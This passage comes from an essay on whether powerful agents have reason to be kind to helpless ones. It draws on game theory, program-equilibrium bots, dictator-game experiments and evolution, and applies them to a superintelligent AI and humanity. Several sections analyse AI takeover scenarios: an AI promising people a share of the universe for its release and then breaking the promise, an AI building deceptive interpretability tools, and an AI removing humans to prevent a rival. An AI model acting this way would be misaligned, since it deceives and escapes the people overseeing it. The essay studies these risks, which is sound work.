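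Being better at recognising other people's dispositions doesn't change this. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes the disposition as one to behave morally "with those similarly disposed", because dealings with such people bring the greatest benefit. The landowner could know for certain that the smallholder was a constrained maximiser and still gain nothing by being one too, because the smallholder has no decision to make that affects the landowner. The smallholder who once owned the banks did have such a decision, which made a trustworthy character worth having. A smallholder who never owned them has nothing comparable to offer.

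### Keeping the disposition after the bargain

Gauthier also needs to show that it is rational to act on the disposition after it has served its purpose. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire. He imagines being alone on an island with another person, where neither can deceive the other. The other person keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make Parfit a slave, so Parfit turns himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit had good reason to become someone who would refuse, but he thinks refusing now would plainly be irrational, because it would kill him.

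According to Parfit, Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational, but later revised his view to avoid this conclusion. Parfit suggests a further revision, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is still in one's interests at the time. But he thinks Gauthier would then show, at most, that it is in one's interests to be trustworthy while negotiating. A person who could break a promise quickly and in secret would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to do so.

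The smallholder cares less about whether keeping the promise is rational than about whether the landowner will keep it. Most people cannot change their character at will, so an honest landowner may go on opening the gate after honesty has stopped being useful. An agent that could rewrite its own motives might promise sincerely, then remove its motive to keep the promise once the gate was finished. If the landowner were such an agent, the smallholder would have to judge both whether it was honest and whether its honesty would last.

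An agent could try to solve this by making itself unable to go back on its word. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe a process like nuclear disarmament, in which two players take turns removing some of their own options. Each checks that the other has taken a step before taking the next. A program could do this by adding code that rules out certain strategies. But each player continues only because the other will stop if it doesn't. A landowner has no such reason to give up options when dealing with a smallholder who has nothing left to give up.

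### Promises by an AI that is still weak

A young AI that offers people a share of the universe in return for its freedom is in the hitchhiker's position. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a laboratory with an AI that it could still shut down, while a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and this AI. The AI would gain a great deal from a binding promise, and Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to suppose that it could make one. They object that people could not tell a binding promise from a lie or an honest mistake.

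They compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the salesman wants $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad should pay only if the chance that it works is at least 80%. But if salesmen can see that the buyer cannot tell, they will bring out the broken cars. Only learning to tell the difference helps the buyer, and having no other option or hearing more promises does not.

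Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a realistic AI would keep its promises only to those who could tell in advance whether it would keep them.

The AI has a reason to hand over half the universe only if the laboratory would otherwise have refused to release it, so it is not enough for the laboratory to guess well. Suppose the laboratory examines its AI, sees a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe, and releases it because a quarter of the universe on average is better than nothing. The laboratory would also have released an AI that looked the same and was going to keep everything. In the condition for trustworthiness, u therefore equals t, so the AI has no reason to keep its word and gets twice as much by breaking it.

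People could ask for less, such as one star system, which might be about one part in 10²⁴ of what the AI could reach. Since c/b would then be tiny, the AI would have a reason to grant this request if there were even that small a chance that its release had depended on its later conduct. A pessimist can reply that a superintelligence could become certain enough to ignore even this chance, since eighty independent pieces of evidence that each halved the odds would be enough. I find this less convincing than the rest of the argument, because evidence about a single past decision is rarely so independent. But the AI would also have to understand what people wanted done with the star system, and people would have to check that it did.

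The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but people would have to trust the tools, and a very capable AI could design them to mislead. An AI that is not yet very capable may be wrong about what it will later want. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to the way few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. If people did learn to read an AI well enough to verify its promise, they could probably use the same knowledge to build one that was kind without any bargain.

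Yudkowsky and Soares give the historical example of the treaties that European powers broke with Native Americans. A tribe that signed had to judge how a government would behave decades later, when different people might be running it and the tribe could no longer resist. But they also note that some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers have generously rewarded foreigners who helped them gain power. They attribute this to human honour, which they do not expect an AI to share.

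### Superrationality

Two agents that reason in the same way may be able to cooperate without reading each other's characters. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that if logic leads one rational player to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, it leads the others to defect too. Rational players, he wrote, "really will think in the same tracks", so they should compare only the outcomes in which they all choose alike, and cooperate. He called this superrationality.

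Suppose two players in a donation game make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice it is. A player who gives can expect mb − c, and one who keeps can expect (1 − m)b. Giving looks at least as good if

2m − 1 ≥ c/b.

When c is 1 and b is 5, m must be at least 0.6. For exact copies m is 1, and giving looks better whenever b is greater than c.

Whether this is a good reason to give depends on a long dispute about rational choice, which Conitzer and Oesterheld trace to the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should consider what it would expect to happen if it learned that it was going to do each act, and choose the act with the best expected result. According to causal decision theory, it should consider only what each act would cause. My giving doesn't cause my copy to give, so on the causal theory I should keep. Few people ever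 face a copy of themselves, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software often might, for instance if two people used the same program to act for them.

The landowner had a reason to be kind only if the mining company could find out how the landowner had behaved. Superrationality would remove this condition for an agent that fears someone stronger. If the company reasons as the landowner does, the landowner's decision to open the gate is evidence that the company will be kind, even if the company never learns of that decision.

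But a company that knows nobody is stronger does not face the landowner's choice. The landowner fears someone upstream and the company doesn't, so the two may reason differently. Promises raise a similar problem. Once the hitchhiker is safely home, he knows that the driver stopped, so paying is no longer evidence of anything he cares about. Some decision theorists therefore recommend choosing the policy the agent would have chosen before it knew these things, and then sticking to it. An agent that did this would pay the driver.

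Nobody has settled which earlier standpoint an agent should use. A landowner who imagines not yet knowing whether they will own the gate or the field below it has a strong reason to favour opening the gate, but one who looks back only as far as buying the gate has none. An indifferent landowner would need an argument that the more generous standpoint is the right one.

None of these theories gives the landowner a reason that depends on the smallholder's reasoning, because the smallholder has no useful choice to make. Even if the two were identical twins who agreed about everything, the landowner's choice would not be evidence of such a choice by the smallholder.

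### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs could have better grounds than similarity for predicting each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2, whoever spends it. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and a dollar spent cleaning the other town's at 0. The table shows, in thousands, the total value to the fund that chooses the row.

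| | Other gives to global warming | Other cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Give to global warming** | 40 | 20 |
| **Clean own streets** | 50 | 30 |

This is a donation game in which c is 10 and b is 20, so both funds clean their streets and each gets 30 when it could have had 40. Suppose each fund hands the decision to a program that can first read the other fund's program. The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both funds use it, each gets 40, and neither could do better by switching. But the programs would not cooperate if their code differed at all.

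Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both would cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. The proof that both cooperate therefore exists, even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

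Oesterheld later found a simpler method. His program cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When it runs against a copy of itself, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes about a hundred simulations on average. Each earlier program then copies that choice.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 40 when it could have earned 50 by defecting. The institute's researchers designed PrudentBot to earn the 50. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

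| Other program | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 40 | 50 |
| Always defects | 30 | 30 |
| FairBot | 40 | 40 |
| PrudentBot | 40 | 40 |

A program that always cooperates passes PrudentBot's first test but fails the second. PrudentBot can read the program's code perfectly, and exploits it because the code shows that it will cooperate unconditionally.

### The helpless as unconditional cooperators

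A weak party that cannot make its conduct depend on how the strong party behaves is in the same position, whatever its character. If the landowner can take the smallholder's vegetables at will, the landowner gets them whether or not the gate opens. However much the smallholder wants to withhold them, the landowner will exploit the smallholder just as PrudentBot exploits a program that never defects. People are in this position when they release an AI if they cannot tell which AIs will keep their promises. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two superintelligences could probably make binding deals by examining each other's minds, but that people could not take part.

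Agents that follow the new decision theories cooperate where others would not, but they do so for gain rather than out of generosity. Newcomb's problem, which Nozick discussed, illustrates this. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that an agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will also take an open box containing $1,000. The condition for superrationality applies here too, with c/b equal to 0.001, so an agent that accepts this reasoning should leave the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if the predictor fills the closed box whatever it predicts, the same agent should take both, because it no longer has to leave the $1,000 to get the million.

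An agent might still choose not to exploit unconditional cooperators if enough other programs would refuse to cooperate with it for doing so. Suppose some of the funds always cooperate, and the rest cooperate only with programs that would not exploit those unconditional cooperators. A program that never exploits anyone gets 40 every time. If one fund in ten always cooperates, an exploiter gets 50 from that one and 30 from each of the others, an average of 32. An exploiter does better than a program that never exploits anyone only if more than half of the funds always cooperate.

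This is third-party punishment without gossip or records, because the punishers can read the offence in the code before anyone commits it. As with other third-party punishment, the punisher can lose by it. A fund that refuses to cooperate with PrudentBot on principle gets 30 when it could have had 40, so it needs some reason to care how PrudentBot treats others. The exploiter should also consider how much each party owns, not just how many parties there are. If one helpless party owns as much as all the other funds together, robbing it may be worth the loss of everyone else's cooperation.

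Some AI researchers conclude that reciprocity is a good strategy only if the agent follows a decision theory of this kind, the other party is good enough at predicting such agents, and the other party has negotiating power. Critics reply that these conditions are too strict for repeated games, where an ordinary self-interested player does well to cooperate with tit for tat, even though the player follows no such theory and tit for tat involves no prediction. Tit for tat arguably has negotiating power, since it affects what the player gets later. But then negotiating power is sometimes enough by itself, and an agent needs all three conditions only when neither side can respond to what the other has done. The critics seem right, but their point does not help the smallholder, who lacks negotiating power in either case.

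### Cooperation without contact

Some defenders of superrationality think a strong party should look for partners much further away. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents that reason in similar ways but will never meet or communicate. Each controls what happens in its own region and may care about what happens in others. A machine that wants paperclips everywhere would gain if distant civilizations made a few, and some of those civilizations might want weak creatures everywhere to live in peace. All could do better if each gave some weight to what the others wanted.

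No one can enforce such an arrangement, so it depends on the evidence that each agent's choice provides about the others' choices. Even very weak evidence could matter. Suppose the probability that any particular distant agent cooperates is higher by one in 100,000 if the machine spares its makers. If there are a million such agents, and each one's cooperation is worth 1 unit to the machine, the expected gain is 10 units. By evidential reasoning, the machine should spare its makers if it would lose less than 10 units by doing so.

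This argument is a better answer to the all-powerful agent than the possibility that someone stronger will arrive. It still holds if the agent becomes sure that nobody will ever threaten it at home, because its partners were never going to threaten it. They are its equals in the sense that matters, since each can do something for the others that they cannot do for themselves. The argument requires the agent to care about distant places. A landowner who wants only the water in this stream, for example, gains nothing from events on another world.

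The weak party takes no part in the exchange. It benefits only if enough of the distant agents care about creatures like it, and even those agents might prefer to use their influence elsewhere. An agent that wants people to flourish could achieve more with the same effort in regions where people are already safe than by bargaining with a hostile machine to make room for them. Other agents will want the machine to do something unrelated, such as build gold obelisks. Defenders can reply that leaving one planet alone would take very few of the machine's resources, so a small amount of concern might be enough. Nobody knows how much concern there is, or how closely a machine's choices would match those of the agents who care.

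A more modest version replaces bargains with norms. Distant reasoners could ask which rules nearly any civilization would support if it expected the others to support them too, without having to simulate one another or agree on terms of trade. They could settle the question with the kind of argument that lets two FairBots cooperate. One plausible rule is that nobody should enter another's territory without consent. This rule would protect the weak if it covered them, and many human moral traditions contain something like it.

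But if the rule emerges from what reasoners would accept, those with more to offer may have more influence over it. A powerful civilization could accept a rule against invading its equals and see no reason to extend it to creatures that control nothing. People who find this approach promising doubt that an AI would automatically discover such norms and obey them. A causal decision theorist would reject the whole argument, since nothing the landowner does to the gate can affect a world that no signal will ever reach.

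## Kindness that expects no return

Suppose the landowner has nobody upstream to fear, needs nothing from the neighbours and cares about no distant world. Some landowners would still open the gate, because they would not want the smallholder's crop to die. The argument against kindness excludes them, because its first premise is that the strong party gives no weight to the weak party's welfare. Experimenters can test how often this premise is true of people by giving them power over a stranger who cannot respond.

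### Giving in the laboratory

In 2011 the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers on the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, and 64% of them gave something. In the ultimatum game, where the stranger can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing, people offer about 40%. The average offer is only about three tenths lower when the stranger can't refuse.

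Taken at face value, these figures mean that the first premise is false of most people. But the dictators may have been thinking of the experimenter rather than the stranger. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) points out that in earlier experiments the experimenter always knew who had given what. A student might have given money to avoid looking greedy, or in the hope of being invited to the next paid experiment.

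They therefore ran a version in which only the dictators could know what they had given. Fourteen students in one room each took an envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of blank paper, and the other two held twenty slips. Each student opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept ten of the twenty pieces of paper and sealed the rest inside, so that every envelope felt the same. A student in the other room who received only blank slips could not tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or had never had any.

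Of the thirty-six students who had money to divide, two-thirds gave nothing and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two gave half, and one gave $9 out of $10. In an earlier experiment with the same sum but without this secrecy, about 20% of dictators gave $4 or more.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people give mainly because they care what others think of them, and expect truly anonymous gifts to be rare. They quote the ethnologist Diamond Jenness, who went to the Arctic in 1913 and saw a year's earnings in fox skins hanging unguarded outside empty cabins. Jenness thought the skins were perfectly safe, because in such a small population a thief had little chance of going unnoticed.

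If they are right, much of the giving in dictator games is indirect reciprocity, with the experimenter playing the same role as the landowner's neighbours. Still, a third of the students gave something when nobody would find out.

How the stronger party got its power also matters. In a 1982 experiment that Hoffman and colleagues describe, pairs of people bargained face to face over $14, and one member of each pair, chosen at random, could take $12 if the two failed to agree. All twelve pairs split the money evenly, so each of the stronger players gave up $5. In a later version, players won the stronger position in a contest, and the instructions said they had earned it. Only four of twenty-two pairs then split the money evenly, and the winners took $12.52 on average.

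When Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) had dictators earn the money and decide in secret, about 95% gave nothing. A landowner who built the gate with their own savings, far from any road, may be more like these dictators than like Engel's average one.

### When the strong can also take

The strong can usually take from the weak as well as give to them, but the standard dictator game allows only giving. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators also take money from the other player. Each player received $5, and the dictator received another $5 and could give away any part of it. In the last version, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity.

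| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 |

A dictator who gives $2 out of concern for the other player's income should still give $2 when taking is possible, because such a person doesn't want to take. Yet giving almost disappeared. List suggests that people work out what others expect of them from the choices available. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish when the only choice is how much to give, but it looks decent enough when the dictator could have taken the other player's money.

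Nicholas Bardsley had already seen a similar change in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of letting dictators take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated the analysis and found the effect significant and large enough to matter.

The last row of the table is encouraging. Of the forty-seven dictators who could take money that the other player had earned, only thirteen did. Thirty-one neither gave nor took, and three gave money away. Declining to steal counts as benevolent conduct in the sense used here, so thirty-four of the forty-seven were benevolent.

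Respect for what other people have worked for may therefore protect the weak better than generosity does, but it protects only what they already have. It would keep the landowner out of the smallholder's vegetable patch without giving the landowner a reason to open the gate.

### People who did not know they were in an experiment

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) ran the dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. An assistant who claimed to be late for the airport gave a waiting stranger $20 in casino chips, while a second assistant, who appeared not to know the first, stood nearby. In one version, the first assistant also mentioned that the stranger could share the chips with the second assistant. Nobody shared any in either version. People gave chips away only in a third version, where they knew they were taking part in an experiment.

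Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) found much more kindness in a test with lost wallets. Their assistants took more than 17,000 wallets to hotels, banks, museums, police stations and similar places in forty countries, told an employee they had found the wallet in the street, and left. Each wallet was a clear plastic case with the owner's email address on business cards inside. Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets that held no money, and 51% of those that held about $13. In three of the countries, some wallets held about $94. Employees there contacted the owner of 72% of these wallets, compared with 46% of those without money.

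People who cared only about money would have been least likely to return the fullest wallets. Cohn and colleagues also left the owner's key out of some wallets, and employees were about nine percentage points less likely to report those. A key is worthless to the finder, so this difference probably reflects concern for the owner. The researchers attribute much of the rest to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves, which grows with the amount of money.

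The employees could have faced some retaliation, since whoever handed in the wallet could have come back to ask about it. But most had little reason to fear discovery, and security cameras did not seem to make them more honest.

The chips were a windfall, and the bystander had no claim to them, whereas each wallet belonged to someone who would miss it. The landowner's case is between the two. The landowner may feel like the people at the bus stop if they think of the water as their own property, or more like the hotel clerk if they think the stream belongs partly to everyone along it.

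### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

The sacrifices in these experiments are small. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) studied a much larger one, Britain's campaign to suppress the Atlantic slave trade between 1807 and 1867. They estimate that it took about 5,000 British lives and nearly 2% of national income a year, and call it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. The people on the slave ships had almost nothing to offer Britain and no way to punish it for ignoring them.

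Some historians have looked for a selfish motive behind abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its sugar colonies were declining and no longer served British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still prosperous when Parliament banned the slave trade. A narrower economic explanation fits the later years better. Once British planters could no longer import slaves, they had an interest in stopping their competitors in Cuba and Brazil from doing so. This might explain why planters would support naval patrols, but not why Parliament had banned the British trade.

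Fear of a stronger agent also played some part. Many abolitionists warned that God would punish a nation that traded in slaves, and those who believed this had a self-interested reason to end the trade.

Kaufmann and Pape's own explanation is mainly about British politics. Protestant Dissenters thought that slavery was a sin and was corrupting Britain itself. They were a minority, but the main parties were so evenly matched that governments often needed the Dissenters' support. Ministers who wanted to stay in office therefore had a reason to pay for the patrols, even if they cared little about Africans.

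If this is right, the campaign combined sincere moral concern among some voters with ordinary reciprocity between voters and politicians. It resembles the case where neighbours who care about the smallholder press a landowner who doesn't. The British state was far stronger than the enslaved people it helped, but its leaders had no such advantage over the voters who wanted those people helped. Compensation also went to those with the power to obstruct reform. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted £20 million to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

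### How reciprocity could produce these motives

Reciprocity may help to explain why people are motivated to be kind even when they expect nothing in return, as someone might be when returning a stranger's key. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) argued this using a computer simulation of evolution. Pairs of simulated players met either once or repeatedly, and each player had only unreliable evidence about which kind of meeting it was. Over many generations, the players evolved to cooperate even when the evidence suggested they would never meet again.

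They did so because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose giving lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5, repeated meetings last ten rounds, and the partner plays tit for tat. In a repeated meeting, a player who always gives scores 40, while one who never gives scores 5, all of it in the first round. In a single meeting, a player scores 4 by giving and 5 by not giving. Mistaking a repeated meeting for a single one therefore loses a player 35, while the opposite mistake loses 1. Giving is better whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in thirty-six.

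The threshold depends on which strategies are available. A more cautious player could keep everything in the first round and start giving only if the partner turned up again. Against tit for tat, this player would get 36 from a repeated meeting, only 4 less than by giving from the start, because the partner would answer the first refusal by refusing in turn. The chance of meeting again must now be at least one in five for immediate giving to be better. Uncertainty still favours some generosity toward strangers, but less than when the only options are always giving and never giving.

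Kinship may also have encouraged kindness that expects no return. Binmore (2006) argues in *Why do people cooperate?* that everyone in an ancestral hunter-gatherer band would have been related to some degree, so Hamilton's rule would have favoured small sacrifices for almost anyone a person met. People may therefore have inherited a readiness to help others without checking whether they were relatives.

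In either case, natural selection favoured the motive because of its average effect over many encounters, but people who have the motive need not think about that effect. A taste for sugar helped people survive when sugar was scarce, and people still enjoy sweet food when it does them no good. Likewise, a kind landowner can be certain that the smallholder will never repay them and still want to save the crop.

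Learning where the motive came from would not show this landowner that opening the gate benefits them, or that it is a mistake. The landowner cares about the smallholder's crop, not about how many descendants a disposition brought their ancestors, so they have no reason to prefer evolution's standard to their own. Reciprocity can therefore help explain why someone whom nobody can reward or punish is kind, although it gives them no reason for the particular act.

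People may also form such dispositions within a single lifetime. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, proposes that people who decide intuitively treat a one-off game like similar situations in everyday life, where they often meet the same people again. If they stop to think, they respond to the game as a one-off. This predicts that people forced to decide quickly will cooperate more. An early study seemed to confirm the prediction, but the researchers had excluded everyone who took too long to answer. Critics objected that the comparison could be misleading because slow and fast decision-makers may differ in other ways.

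### Strong reciprocity

Other researchers, including the economists Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr, think that evolution gave people a genuine preference for rewarding those who cooperate and punishing those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and not just a useful habit that sometimes misfires. Supporters of this theory, called strong reciprocity, suggest that groups with many such people did better in wars and famines than groups without them.

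One of the main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter. Players contributed to a common fund from which everyone benefited, and after ten rounds nearly all of them were contributing nothing. When players could pay a small sum to fine someone a larger one, they learned to cooperate. They fined even people they would never meet again, which a player who cared only about money would not do.

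Strong reciprocity is still a response to what other people do, so it gives the landowner no reason to help a smallholder who can do nothing. But it might protect the weak by moving bystanders to act. In a 2004 experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, a third player watched a dictator divide money and could pay to reduce the dictator's share. About 60% of these observers punished dictators who gave away less than half. Neighbours who behaved like these observers would act against the landowner without expecting any benefit from the smallholder.

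Binmore thinks the theory's supporters have misread their evidence. He argues that people bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory and need time to learn that the game is different. Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. But in experiments on common funds, about 90% end up contributing nothing after enough practice.

His best example comes from the Orma, an East African people who contributed generously to a common fund in an experiment by the anthropologist Jean Ensminger. Her assistants recognised the game at once as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. The custom has strict penalties for people who give nothing, although the experiment had none. The Orma may have been following a rule that makes sense in their villages, where they meet again and can punish each other.

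Contributions may also decline because some people are willing to contribute if others do, but stop when they see others paying nothing. In 1988 the economist James Andreoni told subjects at the end of a game that they would play again, and their contributions rose sharply. If contributions had fallen only because subjects learned that giving was against their interests, restarting the game should have made little difference.

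Binmore also shows that a few sincere reciprocators can produce a lot of cooperation. In his model, eight employers each offer a high or low wage in every period, and nine workers compete for the jobs. A low wage gives employer and worker 0.1 each. A high wage gives each 0.9 if the worker makes an effort, but a worker who shirks gets 1 and the employer gets nothing. One player in eight is a sincere reciprocator and the rest are selfish.

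In the last period, only sincere workers make an effort. A high wage is then worth 0.9/8, or about 0.11, to the employer, slightly more than the 0.1 from a low wage, so even selfish employers offer high wages to the end. Selfish workers make an effort until the last period because an employer they cheated would go back to paying low wages. An observer would see nearly everyone behave well until the last period, when seven in eight workers would shirk.

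Real subjects did something similar in an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, where workers could reward generous employers. Binmore points out that workers did not return the employer's generosity in sixteen of the twenty-six final rounds in which they could have. In the other ten, they returned it even though they had nothing more to gain. A party that is about to become helpless needs people like the workers in those ten rounds, but before the final round they may look just like the others.

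The two schools disagree less than their rhetoric suggests about how much kindness people show without reward. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, that some will occasionally make large ones, and that "only a tiny fraction of saints" will do so regularly. This view also fits the results of the dictator games. It suggests that the first premise, taken literally, is false of most people, but that many of them would leave the gate shut if opening it meant giving up a lot.

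### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Human kindness seems to have grown out of life in small groups of relatives and acquaintances, where our ancestors could not easily tell when a kindness would be returned. A powerful agent with a different history might lack it. Some people hope that enough intelligence would make such an agent kind anyway.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways an AI might become kind. It might be kind because kindness serves its other goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each route is either insufficient or unlikely to work unless people deliberately design the AI to follow it.

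The first route is ordinary reciprocity. Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) reports a talk in which Fox said that this kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, which humans may be unable to do with a superintelligence. *Benevolence* (2012), a LessWrong article that Fox helped to write, adds that kindness to humans is useful to an AI only if the two have roughly equal power. That condition is too strict, because the landowner was far stronger than the smallholder and still had a reason to open the gate when the smallholder could withhold vegetables. But reciprocity does stop giving an AI a reason to be kind once nobody can withhold anything it wants.

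The second route resembles Gauthier's constrained maximisation and has the same weaknesses. It works only if others can recognise the disposition, and an AI that could change its own motives might drop the disposition once it stopped being useful.

The third route is a change in the agent's ultimate goals. People sometimes are kind at first for the sake of their reputation and later come to value kindness in itself, a moral shift that the article on LessWrong traces to Immanuel Kant. The article argues that a very powerful AI would be unlikely to change in this way, because an agent that replaces its goals is usually less likely to achieve the original ones. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would reject a proposal to make it care about people, because fewer paperclips would result.

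This argument applies best to an agent with one clear goal and good control over its own mind. Cannon objects that natural minds, like existing computer programs, have competing goals, and that these minds adjust their behaviour to the situation. He doubts that anything too inflexible to do this would deserve to be called superintelligent. He is right that a mind with conflicting motives could come to want something new, but his objection doesn't explain why it would become kinder. Experience with power could equally weaken any concern for others it began with.

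Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the limits of self-interested kindness, and Cannon answered that the growing influence of the animal rights movement might be evidence to the contrary. Some people have become kinder to animals without any prospect of repayment, which is evidence that concern can spread to creatures that cannot bargain, vote or retaliate. But people also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds, which suggests that people who care only slightly about animals often put the price of meat first.

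Another hope is that a superintelligence would discover that kindness is right and therefore be kind. This requires that moral facts exist and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is moved to do it. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung rejects an objection along these lines to the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any final goal. He expects that a superintelligence with goals bad for humanity would in most cases keep them, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. Such a machine could understand Hume's laws of humanity but lack the sentiment that makes people follow them.

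### Human honour and its imitation

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human honour as an accident of how people evolved. A perfectly calculating creature would keep its word only when breaking it would do more harm than good. People often feel bound by a promise even when nobody could enforce it, perhaps because such feelings were simpler to evolve than reliable calculation and worked well enough in small groups. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why training a machine would produce the same shortcut.

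In his 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares made a similar argument about kindness. One of his points is that people predict what others will do partly by imagining themselves in the same situation, using a brain much like the other person's. Sympathy may be a by-product of this. An AI built very differently from a human brain could learn to predict people's pain without responding as if the pain were its own.

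The opposing case is that training might give an AI some actual concern for people, even if nobody knows how to ensure it. Developers train language models on an enormous record of human conduct. The models learn to continue conversations in which people comfort each other, keep promises and object to cruelty, and further training rewards helpful behaviour. The AI would not need to repeat human evolution to acquire some of its results, just as a child can learn a custom without living through the events that gave rise to it.

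But the same record is full of betrayal and conquest, and a machine can learn to describe concern without having any. If a language model shared the money in a dictator game, that would be only weak evidence of concern. The model has no obvious use for money, its training data probably includes many papers about the game, and its developer can still retrain it. Such an experiment cannot rule out future punishment for the model, just as the cardboard box that Hoffman and colleagues gave their students could not rule it out for them.

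### When slight concern is enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI would not need to care about people very much to spare them. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he described a weak form of kindness, which gives some weight to the preferences of existing weaker agents. Humans have at least a little of this kindness, and he thought it plausible that an AI shaped by human data would too. If leaving people alone took only a tiny share of the AI's resources, even slight concern for them could be enough for it to do so.

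An agent that adds a fraction w of another's payoff to its own will be kind only if w exceeds c/b, which is one fifth in the landowner's case. If a new mechanism reduced the landowner's loss from 1 to 0.001, any w above one in 5,000 would be enough, so the smallholder would be safe even with a landowner who cared very little about them.

Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun and devoted one billionth of the light to people's welfare could therefore supply Earth with more than twice what it receives now.

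Whether slight concern would lead to any such share depends on how the agent weighs one goal against another. People often satisfy several goals in part, because a little more of something they already have in abundance is worth little to them. A landowner with a thousand full reservoirs would barely miss one day's water. For a machine that values every paperclip equally, another paperclip is worth as much as the first. However many trillions it already has, it will give up a billion to save people only if it values their survival more than a billion paperclips. A small w could still be enough, since b includes everything billions of people would gain by staying alive.

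The sacrifice may also be larger than the lost sunlight, since c would have to include any delay to the machine's expansion into space. People left free might also build a rival machine. A strong party that feared this would have to count that danger as well as the resources people used, and might find it easier to remove them than to watch them.

The agent must also care about people's welfare as people themselves understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI wanted something resembling happy humans, the humans who now exist would probably not be the best way to get it. Human affection for dogs has given many of them comfortable lives, but it has also produced flat-faced breeds that struggle to breathe. An AI slightly fond of people might likewise keep only the features it liked. Christiano's version of kindness would avoid this because it is concern for what existing agents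 want, but it is a more specific trait for a machine to acquire.

When little else is at stake, a slight dislike could be as decisive as a slight concern. If an AI wanted to study human brains, or simply preferred a planet without people, that desire could outweigh an equally weak wish to spare them. When kindness takes so little effort, the outcome therefore depends on motives too weak for anyone to have noticed while the agent still needed other people's help. An agent that gives the smallholder no weight would not open the gate even if it took only the touch of a finger.
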